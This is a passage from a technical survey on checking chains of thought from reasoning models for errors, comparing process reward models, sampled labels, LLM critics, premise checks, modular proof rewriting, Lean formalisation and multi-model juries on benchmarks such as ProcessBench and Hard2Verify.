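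These procedures suit solutions of perhaps ten steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who tried to find the errors in a longer chain. Some started with the model's plan, others checked key assumptions or results, and one looked for repetition as a sign of trouble. Several found the chain too long and disorganised to follow, and four couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises where the model had changed course. The survey doesn't measure how many errors such readers miss, but people who check different parts of a chain will probably find different errors.

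The team then built a tool that shows which steps depend on which and marks suspected errors. Sixteen people tried it on two chains and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, though this measures their satisfaction, not how many errors they found. One participant noticed that the model had recalled some baseball statistics with the words "but I'm not sure" and then treated them as established facts in later steps, a mistake that is easy to miss when reading line by line.

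### Process reward models

Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K. It reads a solution once and, after each step, estimates the probability that the step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. The team had a model write many solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Picking the highest-scoring solution gave the right answer to 78.2% of the problems, more than majority voting or picking with a scoring model trained only on final answers.

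Multiplying the step scores penalises longer solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a solution of 10 steps scores 0.82 and one of 50 steps scores 0.36. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, though it did slightly worse in the team's tests. A process reward model of this kind also outputs scores without explanations, so a person who sees a low score still has to work out what is wrong.

### Labels estimated by sampling

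Human labels are expensive, so many developers now estimate them by a method from *Math-Shepherd* (2023). It needs a problem with a known answer and a solution that a model has written:

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a model, called the completer, finish it several times from there.
3. Count how many of these continuations reach the right answer.

If 3 of 8 continuations succeed, the step's "soft" label is 0.375. Its "hard" label is 1, because one success is enough. Both labels are 0 only if all eight continuations fail.

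Neither label measures whether the step is true. In the cosine chain, step 3 used a false identity to turn cos 208° into cos 28°. One continuation might return to cos 208° because the signs differ, and reach the right answer, 152. Another might use the false identity again, which also gives 152. If 3 of 8 continuations reached 152 in either way, the false step would get a hard label of 1. A correct first step on an Olympiad problem could get 0 because the completer can't solve the rest.

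Suppose each continuation has a chance q of reaching the right answer. With eight continuations, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

1 − (1 − q)⁸

For q = 10% this is 57%, whether the step is true or false. For q = 2%, which is plausible for a correct step on a very hard problem, it is 15%, so the method would usually mark the step as wrong. *SCAN* (2025) similarly argues that the resulting models learn the completer's chance of success from a given step. To limit such errors on hard problems, *GenPRM* (2025) adjusts the number of continuations to the completer's success rate on the problem.

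Soft labels are also noisy. If the true chance is 0.375, a second set of eight continuations could easily give 0.25 or 0.5. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the result as a count, such as 3 successes in 8 attempts, rather than an exact probability.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared process reward models trained on labels from different sources. They trained one on 860,000 solutions labelled by sampling, one on the same solutions labelled by a general language model, and one on 264,000 solutions from PRM800K. The first column below gives each model's score on *ProcessBench*, which is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions where it found the first error and the share of sound solutions it passed. The second column gives the accuracy of the final answers when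 each model picked the best of eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Finding the first error | Picking a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the columns. The differences in the second column are small, but they are consistent with sampling training a model to predict right answers rather than correct steps. Another result also supports this explanation. On solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, a model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K.

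Zhang and colleagues improved the sampled labels by keeping only solutions where sampling and the language model agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, but training on that portion worked about as well as training on all of the language model's labels.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Eight continuations from each step of a 32-step solution add up to 256. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search that uses less computation. It tests step 16 first, then an earlier step if the continuations fail or a later one if they succeed. This takes about five tests, or 40 continuations. The search assumes that a chain can't recover once it has gone wrong, which is a poor assumption for reasoning models.

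Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, first test the steps where the model's uncertainty about its own words rose most. They label every step correct in solutions with right answers, without testing any of them. Their problems came from MATH, and in *ProcessBench* nearly a fifth of the MATH solutions with right answers contained an error. Training on such labels teaches a model to accept flawed steps when the final answer is right.

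### Scoring errors by type

A low step score can mean that the step is false or that it does not help solve the problem. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* distinguishes these cases with a model, PathFinder-PRM, that processes each step twice. On the first pass, it predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as the false cosine identity, and whether it contains a consistency error, such as answering 208 when the question sets a limit of 180. On the second pass, it uses those two predictions to score whether the step is both correct and useful.

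Most of its training data came from PRM800K. The team took positive labels to mean "no error, useful" and neutral ones to mean "no error, not useful". For negative labels, another language model classified the error, so the error types are only as reliable as that model's judgement. Treating neutral steps as free of errors is also a little generous, because Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels for steps that were "subtly misleading".

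PathFinder-PRM scored 69.5 on *ProcessBench*. It scored 67.0 without the two error types and 67.6 with a single pass, so the extra structure helped a little, although the single-pass version was better at spotting redundant and circular steps. The best model of the same size from Zhang and colleagues scored 73.5, but it was trained on more than three times as much data.

### Critics

A critic is a general language model, with no special training for the task, that is prompted to find errors in a chain. In the simplest version, the critic reads the whole chain at once. *Graph of Verification* (2025) includes a typical prompt, in which the paragraphs are numbered and the critic must return the number of the earliest one with an error, or −1 if there is none. Unlike most process reward models, a critic can also explain why it marked a step wrong, and a person can check that explanation.

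Early critics were poor at finding errors when they read a whole chain. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on whole chains from six kinds of task, half of them valid and half flawed. The model accepted 97% of the valid chains but caught only 7% of the flawed ones. Newer models do far better. On competition proofs, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs.

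The alternative is to check one step at a time. The critic in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gets the problem, the current step, and the steps before and after it. It may use the later steps to see where the solution is going, but it must judge the current step only on whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. This focuses the critic on one inference but takes more compute, because the critic has to read most of the chain again for every step.

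It also multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If a critic wrongly flags a correct step with probability f, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in a sound chain of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the critic wrongly flags 2% of correct steps (f = 2%), it would reject 18% of sound 10-step chains and 87% of sound 100-step chains. For it to reject only 10% of sound 100-step chains, f would have to be about 0.1%. A real critic's mistakes are not fully independent, so these numbers are only a guide.

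Wrong steps are often rare, so most of the steps a critic flags can turn out to be correct. If 2 steps in 100 are wrong, and a critic catches both but also flags 5% of the correct ones, about five of its seven flags will be false.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice when they had people mark 1,171 checkable sentences in 13 long chains and then tested GPT-5 as a critic. With one prompt, GPT-5 found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. With another prompt, which the team adapted from a test on longer sections, it found only 4% of the errors. A critic's score therefore depends heavily on the prompt as well as the model.

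Running a critic several times can help, depending on how one combines the results. If a single flag is enough to reject a step, more runs catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. A majority vote removes some of the critic's random mistakes but not the ones it makes every time. When Ling and colleagues went from one vote per step to ten on simple arithmetic problems, the share of valid chains that passed rose from 86% to 92%, but the share of flawed ones caught rose only from 38% to 40%.

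### Checking a step against its premises

Most steps depend on only a few earlier statements, and the rest of the chain can distract a critic. Ling and colleagues therefore had the model write its chains in a fixed format. It first numbered the facts in the question, then listed after each step the numbers of the statements it relied on. A critic could then check each step with only those statements in view. Their results with GPT-3.5, averaged over the six tasks, were:

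| What the critic saw | Valid chains passed | Flawed chains caught |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chain at once | 97% | 7% |
| One step and everything before it | 66% | 48% |
| One step and its premises | 85% | 54% |

Checking one step at a time accounted for most of the extra errors caught, while removing irrelevant statements mainly reduced false alarms. The gains also depended on a worked example in the prompt. Without one, the premise-only check caught only 31% of flawed chains.

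The method failed on joining the last letters of several words, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and little can be left out. It also missed errors where the model misread the problem. In one example, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then gets 27 pennies and 19 pennies from her parents, and the question is how many pennies she has. The model converted the quarters to cents and started from 267. The arithmetic is right if "pennies" means cents, so the critic flagged no error.

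Mukherjee and colleagues made the method work on ordinary chains, which don't list their premises. They prompt a model to identify the earlier steps that each step relies on. With two more prompts, the model checks the step's mathematics on its own and its logic against those premises. A simple program then follows the links between steps and marks any valid step that depends on a wrong one, such as step 4 of the cosine chain.

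The program greatly improved detection of these inherited errors. In solutions to grade-school problems that reached wrong answers, GPT-4o recognised 13% of them when it saw the full chain and 45% with the new method. For steps with a fault of their own, the figure rose from 48% to 55%. Another language model supplied the reference labels, and the researchers disagreed with 5 of the 71 they checked.

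The drawback was more false alarms, especially with small models. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH solutions with correct answers fell from 91% to 51%. If a model overlooks a premise, a valid step looks unsupported.

A logic solver, a program that tests whether one formula follows from others, can replace the critic in the final check, but a language model first has to translate the step and its premises into formulas. *LogicTrack* (2026) translates and checks each step in turn, and backtracks as soon as one fails. Everyday reasoning leaves many premises unstated, so if a step neither follows from earlier statements nor contradicts them, the method in *VeriCoT* (2025) has a language model propose the missing premises. It keeps those that are consistent with the statements and premises it already has. A premise that passes this test can still be false, and can then make a bad step look valid.

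Chen and colleagues combined a logic solver with web searches for factual claims. Their tool found 80% of the errors in the 13 chains, more than GPT-5 did alone. Only 31% of its flags were right, partly because it did not fill in missing premises, so even a small unstated assumption made a step fail the logic check. They accepted this because a user can dismiss a false flag more easily than search a whole chain for a missed error.

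### Splitting a proof into modules

Research proofs often rely on definitions and results that are spread over many pages. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* deals with this by having a language model rewrite the proof before anyone checks it. The rewritten proof is still in ordinary language, but it consists of separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The method then works as follows:

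1. A model compares the new version with the original and corrects any differences.
2. A critic checks each module on its own, assuming that the other results it uses are correct.
3. Another prompt sorts serious errors from trivial ones, as strictly as the user wants.
4. The whole process can run several times, and one rejection is enough to reject the proof.

One solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad proved early on that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. It later treated this as proof that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since S could contain 1 and −2. The rewritten proof put the early result next to the argument that misused it, and the critic caught the mistake.

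The team compared the method with an ordinary whole-proof critic that used the same language model. On the competition proofs from *Hard2Verify*, both found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the new method raised 28% fewer false flags per proof. The gain was clearer on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors, where the new method found more of the 109 known errors. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of these errors after eight runs.

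The third test used the 16 selected proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 and a single run, the new method found 66% of the errors and the ordinary critic found 54%, a difference of only about three errors. About three-quarters of each method's flags were right.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the rewriting itself. On the competition proofs, a critic that read the rewritten version in one go still did better than one that read the original. But the model may change the argument while rewriting it, either by repairing a mistake without mentioning it or by adding a new one, and the comparison in the first step is only another model's judgement.

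### Machine-checked proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which both a theorem and its proof are written as code. A small program checks every inference against fixed rules. If it accepts the proof and the code adds no unproved assumptions, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

This guarantee covers only the theorem as written in the code, so someone still has to check that it matches the intended problem. If a formal version of the cosine problem omitted the requirement that n be between 0 and 180, Lean would accept a proof that n = 208 works, because cos 208° equals cos 568°. The cosine function in Mathlib, Lean's main library, takes angles in radians, so a version that didn't convert the degrees would be about different angles. The theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, which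 makes it easier to check, but it may depend on long definitions.

Lean can also check the steps of an informal chain if a model translates them one by one. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps this way to train a checker. One solution used n = 1 as a number larger than an arbitrary N, and the translation correctly failed. Another used the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation referred to the library's version of this fact by a name that Lean didn't accept, so the sound step was labeled "incorrect". A failed check is therefore much weaker evidence that a step is wrong than a successful check is that a step is right.

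The trained checker also tended to flag errors earlier than *ProcessBench*'s annotators. *LeanPRM* attributes this mostly to its labels, which mark any unjustified step as wrong even if the step is true, but it does not test this explanation.

Even a successful check can miss errors in a chain. If the model translating the chain into Lean fixes a faulty step, Lean will accept a proof that the chain doesn't contain. Much of a long chain, such as a plan or a guess about which method to try, also contains no claim that Lean could check.

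Translation can also be slow. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* points out that formal libraries lack much of the material modern research needs, and formalising a research result can take experts months or years even with AI's help. That estimate may already be too pessimistic for some results, since part of the collection OpenAI released in October 2026 came with machine-checkable proofs.

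### Choosing between the methods

The costs below are rough, and the last column lists typical misses, not the only ones.

| Method | Main cost | What it can check | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reading | Expert time | Any chain short enough to follow | Errors in parts the reader skips, or beyond the reader's knowledge |
| Process reward model, human labels | Labelling once, then cheap | Chains similar to its training data | Unfamiliar kinds of error |
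| Process reward model, sampled labels | Heavy computation once, then cheap | As above, but training needs problems with known answers | False steps that can still lead to the right answer |
| Critic, whole chain | One call to a model | Any text that fits in the prompt | Local slips in long chains |
| Critic, step by step | One call per step | Any chain that divides into steps | Misread questions |
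| Premise check | Several calls per step | Chains with traceable premises | Misread questions, false facts that the critic also believes |
| Proof in modules | Rewriting, then one call per module | Written proofs, including research | Errors that the rewriting removes |
| Lean | Full formal translation | Mathematics that its libraries can express | A formal statement that differs from the problem |

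Some of these methods can catch errors that others miss. The premise check missed the misread "pennies", but sampling would probably catch it, because most continuations from 267 would end in a wrong total. Sampling would often miss the false cosine identity, but a premise check has a good chance of catching it because the formula doesn't follow from the symmetry the chain cites.

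## How reliable are these checks on hard problems?

Checks on chains of thought become less reliable as problems get harder. The best general language models catch about four in five wrong steps in solutions to Olympiad-level problems, while some weaker models catch only one in ten. Checkers have particular trouble with chains that reach the right answer through a faulty step, because nothing about the answer suggests a mistake.

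### How to score a checker

A checker can pass a wrong step or flag a correct one, and plain accuracy can hide a strong tendency towards either mistake. Pandit and colleagues therefore use two scores that give correct and wrong steps equal weight. If p is the share of correct steps that a checker passes, and c is the share of wrong steps that it catches, then

balanced accuracy = (p + c) / 2

balanced F1 = 2pc / (p + c)

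Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of p and c, so it is low whenever either is low. Zheng and colleagues use the same measure in *ProcessBench* and call it F1. Elsewhere, "F1" usually means a different score, which combines c with the share of a checker's flags that are right.

The table shows how four invented checkers would score on the steps in *Hard2Verify*, of which 1,080 are correct and 780 are wrong.

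| Invented checker | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every step | 100% | 0% | 58 | 50 | 0 |
| Flags every step | 0% | 100% | 42 | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 95% | 20% | 64 | 57.5 | 33 |
| Even-handed | 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A checker that passes every step still gets 58% of its verdicts right. Its balanced accuracy is 50, no better than tossing a coin for each step, and its balanced F1 is 0. The lenient checker misses four in five wrong steps, and its balanced F1 of 33 reflects this much more clearly than its plain accuracy of 64.

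### Scores fall as problems get harder

The decline is already visible within *ProcessBench*. A checker gets no credit there for noticing that a solution is flawed if it points to the wrong step. These are some of the balanced F1 scores that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2024:

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
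| GPT-4o (ordinary model) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Process reward model, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |

Nearly every checker did worse on the Olympiad collections than on grade-school problems. Scores fell by 11 points for the reasoning model and by 50 for Skywork's process reward model. Part of Skywork's drop may come from its pass mark, the score below which a step counts as wrong, because the team chose the one that worked best on GSM8K. Some of the general decline may come from the labels, since the human annotators agreed less often on harder problems.

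In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues published a harder test, *Hard2Verify*. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. They kept 200 solutions, which contained 1,860 steps in total. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking every step and judged 58% of the steps correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

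Annotators marked strictly, failing any step that built on an earlier mistake and giving no credit for "X follows from Y" if the solution had not properly justified Y. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a checker can't simply compare the last line with a memorized answer.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the best process reward models on *ProcessBench*, scored 78.3 there and 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. The score of Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model prompted as a critic, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Harder problems explain only part of these drops, because *Hard2Verify* also used solutions from stronger models, whose mistakes are probably subtler, and stricter marking rules.

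The process reward model scored 37.3, which is much better than chance on this task, but it still missed most of what it was meant to find. A solution in *Hard2Verify* has about nine steps, so a checker that picked evenly between those steps and "no error" would score about 10. Pandit and colleagues put random guessing at 50 and describe 37.3 as far below it, which is too harsh for this task.

### Weak checkers pass almost everything

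When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step, the weaker critics failed because they marked nearly all steps correct. The two balanced scores are enough to work out how often each model passed correct steps and caught wrong ones, which gives the last two columns below:

| Critic (2025) | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
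| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 83.1 | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 24.7 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 18.4 | 98% | 10% |

All six models passed most of the correct steps. They differed mainly in how many wrong ones they caught, from 79% down to 10%.

Many of the missed errors were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were equal everywhere after showing only that they agreed at a single point. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

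A checker can score well on this test and still be wrong in most of its flags in ordinary use, where wrong steps may be rarer. At GPT-5's rates, about 91% of flags would be correct on *Hard2Verify*, but only about 42% if 5% of the steps were wrong.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which the team takes as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this result is easy to achieve, because a checker that accepts every step would match the share written correctly, and a model beats that share if it catches even slightly more errors than it raises false alarms. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* cites less hopeful evidence about Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad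 but was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs.

Errors by stronger models are also harder to find. All three checkers caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with Gemini's. The same checkers may therefore do worse on newer models' solutions than their *Hard2Verify* scores suggest.

### Long chains from reasoning models

The solutions in *Hard2Verify* are finished write-ups, without the false starts of a reasoning model's chain. In early 2025, He and colleagues tested checkers on DeltaBench, their benchmark of long chains in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. People marked the chains section by section.

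The best critic, GPT-4-turbo, had an ordinary F1 score of 40.8. This measure combines the share of wrong sections a critic catches with the share of its flags that are right, so it isn't comparable with the balanced scores above. Early reasoning models were no better at finding errors than ordinary models, and o1-preview did worse than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models. A model that checks its own chain may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

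Later models have improved on this only slightly. When *Reasoning Jury* scored newer models the same way in August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 43.4 and GPT-5.4 got 47.2. Some of that gain may come from a more detailed prompt. In an average chain, GPT-5.4 found about two-thirds of the marked sections, but only 43% of its flags were right.

Top scores on *Hard2Verify* seem to have stalled. GPT-5 scored 85.8 in 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the same prompt in 2026. The newer model may be no better at this task, or both may be close to the limit set by mistakes and borderline cases in the human labels.

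### Combining several checkers

A single checker that misses an error may catch it on another attempt, and a different model may catch it straight away. *Reasoning Jury*, by a team at Amazon, uses this by having several models ("jurors") read a chain independently. Each juror lists the defects it finds, with the steps concerned, an explanation, a severity and a quotation from the chain. The system then combines the lists in one of two ways:

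- **Consolidation:** one model reads the problem, the chain and all the lists. It verifies each finding, merges duplicates and adds anything the jurors missed.
- **Deliberation:** the jurors debate their findings over several turns. A moderator decides who speaks next and writes the final verdict. It sees only the jurors' findings and arguments, not the problem or the chain, so that it is less likely to push its own view of the mathematics.

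The team tested both on *Hard2Verify*. The margin of error for the balanced F1 scores below is about 3 points for most juries and GPT-5.4, and 3 to 5 points for the other single models.

| Checker (2026) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b alone, three separate runs | 67.3 to 69.3 |
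| Three gpt-oss-120b jurors, majority vote | 67.4 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b jurors, every flag counts | 80.2 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b jurors, consolidation | 80.3 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b jurors, deliberation | 82.3 |
| Four strong models without GPT-5.4, deliberation | 81.7 |
| The same four with GPT-5.4, deliberation | 84.4 |

Three copies of an open model, working as a jury, beat every individual frontier model except GPT-5.4. Checking all 200 solutions cost $12.35 with the deliberating jury and $6.50 with the consolidating one, compared with $79.13 for one pass by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 did so well alone that adding four jurors raised its score by only half a point.

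Most of the gain came from having more jurors. Accepting every flag from any of the three jurors gave 80.2, and debate added only about two points. With three copies of a weaker model, Qwen3.6-27B, accepting every flag worked slightly better than debate (73.5 against 72.5). Debate does produce a single list without duplicates or contradictions, which is useful to a human reader, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

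The comparison with frontier models is also a little unfair because it pools three readings by the open model but uses only one by Claude Opus 4.6. Pooling several Opus readings would probably raise its score too, though it would cost even more.

Majority voting didn't help because the voting models rarely flagged exactly the same steps. Most single models missed many errors but were usually right when they did flag a step, so requiring a majority discarded correct flags. This may explain an earlier result from Pandit and colleagues, who took a majority vote over up to 16 quick readings by gpt-oss-20B and found almost no improvement. They concluded that checking is a sequential task, which benefits more from longer reasoning than from repeated attempts. Longer reasoning did help, raising gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6. But they showed only that majority voting doesn't work, and pooling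 the flags from the repeated readings might have helped.

### What the jury found in AIME solutions

*Reasoning Jury* also looked at how defects relate to final answers. The team had Nemotron 3 Super, an open reasoning model, attempt each of the 30 problems from the 2026 AIME competition 64 times. It answered 80% of the 1,920 attempts correctly. A jury of four other open models then read every chain, with these results:

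| Chains | Defects per chain | "Fatal" defects per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Wrong answer | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The jury flagged at least one defect, not counting remarks it rated as neutral, in 372 of the 384 chains with wrong answers and in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers (about a third).

No person checked the jury's opinions, so the counts can't show how often the right answers depended on faulty steps. Some of the defects also have little to do with false reasoning, such as the roughly 7.5% that were cut-off or otherwise incomplete solutions. The jurors may also have been able to solve many of these problems themselves, in which case a wrong final answer would have led them to look harder for a mistake.

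The team used the answer key to test whether the findings are useful. For each of the 877 flagged chains, they had Nemotron solve the problem again under two conditions. In one, it was given only the locations of the suspect steps. In the other, it was also given the jury's explanation of each defect and judgment of its severity.

| Feedback | Right answers | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost |
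|---|---|---|---|
| Before the retry | 57.6% | | |
| Locations only | 71.2% | 146 of 372 | 27 of 505 |
| Locations, explanations and severity | 76.2% | 181 of 372 | 18 of 505 |

The explanations and severity ratings together added five percentage points. This is good evidence that the explanations contained something useful, although some of them went beyond diagnosing the error and gave the corrected value.

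The larger rise, from 57.6% to 71.2%, is harder to interpret because the team didn't test a retry without feedback. Nemotron might have fixed many of its wrong answers simply by trying again.

### Checking the argument or checking the answer

Checkers can easily get more help in a test than they would in practice. In September 2026, Yeadon and colleagues examined the most obvious kind of help, the correct final answer. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write a numbered solution to each of 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. This gave 237 chains, none with planted errors.

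Physicists labeled 174 of the chains, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately labeled all of them through a structured debate. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The two sides agreed on whether the final answer was right in 95.6% of cases and on whether the chain contained an error in 79.3%. When both named a first wrong step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

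After a pilot, the team dropped two other labels, one for the type of each error and one for the coherence of each chain. Annotators had chosen one of just two error types three-quarters of the time, and had given nearly every chain the same coherence rating.

The final labels divided the chains into 130 with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer and an error somewhere in the steps. Most of the errors in the last group did no damage:

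- 8 were in an approach that the model abandoned or a claim that it later corrected.
- 7 were in side remarks that the question didn't ask for.
- 7 were numerical or algebraic mistakes that didn't affect the conclusion.
- 2 left the right answer without a valid argument.

In one of those last two, part of the question asked whether a resonance frequency would go up or down when a mute was put on a violin's bridge. The model argued that an amplitude would go down, and answered "down". The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

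Errors appeared in 16% of the right answers, but only about 1% of the right answers lacked a valid argument, so the share with errors doesn't show much about how many were lucky. Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a plausible claim as an error merely for lacking a justification. Both figures might well be higher under the stricter rule used in *Hard2Verify*.

#### What happened when checkers saw the true answer

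Eight models then checked the chains, first without the answer and later with it. When the prompt gave the answer, it also warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The table gives averages over the eight models (the first two rows are worked out from the team's other figures):

| | No answer shown | True answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer chains flagged | about 65% | about 95% |
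| Right-answer chains with an error flagged | about 52% | about 44% |
| Clean chains flagged by mistake | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| First wrong step named exactly | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7 | 79.6 |

Giving the checkers the true answer raised their balanced accuracy considerably. But almost all of the extra errors they caught were in chains with a wrong final answer, where comparing the last line with the true answer is enough to reveal an error. On chains that contained an error but reached the right answer, the checkers did no better and perhaps slightly worse. There were only 24 such chains, so the apparent fall could be due to chance.

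The overall score can be very misleading. Suppose a program reads only the last line of each chain and flags the chain if the final answer is wrong. It catches 83 of the 107 flawed chains (77.6%), missing the 24 that reach the right answer, and it never flags a clean one. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (77.6 + 100) / 2, or 88.8. That is higher than the average for language models that had the answer and read the whole chain, even though the program can't find faulty steps.

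#### What happened when the answer was false

These comparisons still involve different chains, and errors may be easier to find in some than in others. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each chain the same and changed only the answer they showed the checkers, using seven of the eight models.

Checkers reviewed 82 chains with wrong answers after being told that each chain's answer was correct. They flagged these chains 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they saw no answer. In 177 cases, a checker had found the exact first error without seeing any answer. The checker passed the chain in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, but in only 2 when given the true one.

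The reverse also happened when the team gave the checker a wrong answer as the correct one for 50 clean chains. Flags rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the newly flagged chains, the false answer led the checker to flag a step in the middle of the argument, where the labels showed no error. An explanation that names a specific step can therefore look like careful checking when it only accounts for a mismatch between the final answers.

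False answers also misled stronger models. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the chains with wrong answers when it was given no answer, but only 19% when it was given a false answer that matched the chain's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

A checker can reasonably use a reference answer when there are good grounds to trust it, but answer keys are sometimes wrong. Of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a faulty reference answer. If a model makes the same mistake as the key, a checker that relies on the key will tend to approve the chain.

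### When nobody knows the answer

People most need a reliable checker when they don't already have the answer, as in research. In the physics test, the checkers averaged a balanced accuracy of 63.7 without the reference answer, while the same checkers averaged 79.6 with it. Published detection rates from tests that supply a reference answer may therefore overstate what a checker can do without one.

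Scores varied widely between models. Without the answer, Claude Fable 5 scored 84.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.5, while the other six scored between 52.5 and 64.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the weakest, flagged 92% of the clean chains. The weak critics on *Hard2Verify* had the opposite problem and passed almost everything. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats both as differences in "strictness", a checker's tendency to accept or reject steps.

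Checking a chain while a model is still writing it is even harder, because the chain has no conclusion yet. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed the steps one at a time, average balanced accuracy fell to 61.4, and the checkers located the first error exactly in only 20% of flawed chains. Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the extra false alarms that step-by-step checking causes.

For the main scores on *ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify*, the critics had no reference answer to compare a solution with. But a checker that can solve the problem itself, or has memorized the answer in training, can still compare the solution's conclusion with that answer. *Reasoning Jury* raises this concern about *ProcessBench*, whose problems had been public for years.

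Checkers may do worse on harder collections partly because comparing final answers catches fewer flawed solutions there. In *ProcessBench*, 97% of the flawed GSM8K solutions end in a wrong answer, but only 66% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions do. A checker that solves a GSM8K problem correctly can therefore detect nearly every flawed solution by comparing answers, though it still has to locate the error. On Omni-MATH, the checker is less likely to get the right answer, and even when it does, about a third of the flawed solutions have the same answer. Nobody has measured how much of the decline this accounts for. Separate scores for flawed solutions with right answers and those with wrong answers would help to show it.

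Proofs better show how well checkers work when there is no answer to compare. The critics in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* found about 90% of the wrong steps in competition proofs but only about 60% of the known errors in research papers. The papers were harder and also much longer.

Running a critic several times doesn't always catch many of the errors that a single run misses. On the research proofs from First Proof, pooling several runs raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71% when the critic checked each proof in modules, and barely helped when it read the whole proof at once.

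## Can a wrong step be detected inside the model?

A wrong step can sometimes be detected inside the model. When a small language model does arithmetic, a tool that traces its internal computation can distinguish wrong steps from right ones fairly well. The tool does much worse on school word problems. Simpler tools can often detect that a reasoning model's answer will be wrong, but in the most careful test so far they could not locate where in a long chain the model went wrong.

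A critic that reads the text has to work out for itself whether a step is right, and on research problems it often can't. Researchers look inside the model in the hope that a wrong computation looks different from a correct one, even when nobody knows the answer.

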